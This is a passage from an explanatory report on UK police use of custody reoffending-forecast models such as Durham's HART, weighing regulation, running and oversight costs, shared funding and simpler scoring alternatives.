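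Others want firmer rules. Liberty is campaigning for a regulator that can enforce its demands. A House of Lords bill would have required public bodies to keep automatic logs and ensure that final decision-makers could challenge a system's output. Shoosmiths thought in January 2026 that the bill was unlikely to progress without government support. The Home Affairs Committee's *New inquiry* (2026), announced on 25 November, will examine whether police technology is delivering its intended benefits.

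### Can forces afford it?

Durham said it gave up HART because of the cost of constantly refining the model and meeting ethical and legal requirements. Other forces should expect both the model and its human oversight to need continued funding.

Officers' time may be the smaller part of what it takes to keep the forecast advisory. Suppose that recording a view, speaking to the suspect and writing a reason add ten minutes to each case. For the 22,265 assessments Fair Trials counted, that would be about 3,700 hours, or roughly half of one full-time post over the years of use. The average understates the difficulty, because the ten minutes may be needed when six people are waiting at the desk, but a force could probably still find the time.

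The College of Policing's *Scoping, risk and commissioning* tells forces to budget for a model's data systems, hosting, testing, maintenance and training, along with the person who uses its output and any extra work it creates. Kent and colleagues note that forces have few, if any, staff who can retrain a model or tell when it has stopped working properly.

Sharing could reduce these costs. The government has promised £115 million over three years for police AI and automation, and PoliceAI can help forces with set-up and training costs. But forces will normally host and run the models themselves, and *Evolve* tells them to retest a supplier's system on their own data. PoliceAI's first-year priorities include case files, CCTV and disclosure, but not custody forecasts of reoffending.

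A simpler model would also be cheaper. Kent and colleagues argue that many tools collect more information than they need and that fewer variables could predict just as well. A points system with few variables would be easier to maintain than a model with 509 decision trees, and a sergeant could see which facts had raised a suspect's score.

The forecast's benefit has to justify what the force spends on it. HART was only slightly more accurate overall than Durham's officers, although it was noticeably better when it forecast low risk. The College of Policing's *Deciding when to use AI* (2025) warns against treating AI as a default solution when another approach may cost less and carry less risk.

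A force that can afford the model but not the checks should therefore not use the model. It could still have sergeants record short reasons for their decisions. It could also review a random sample of those decisions and tell sergeants what happened to the people they released.
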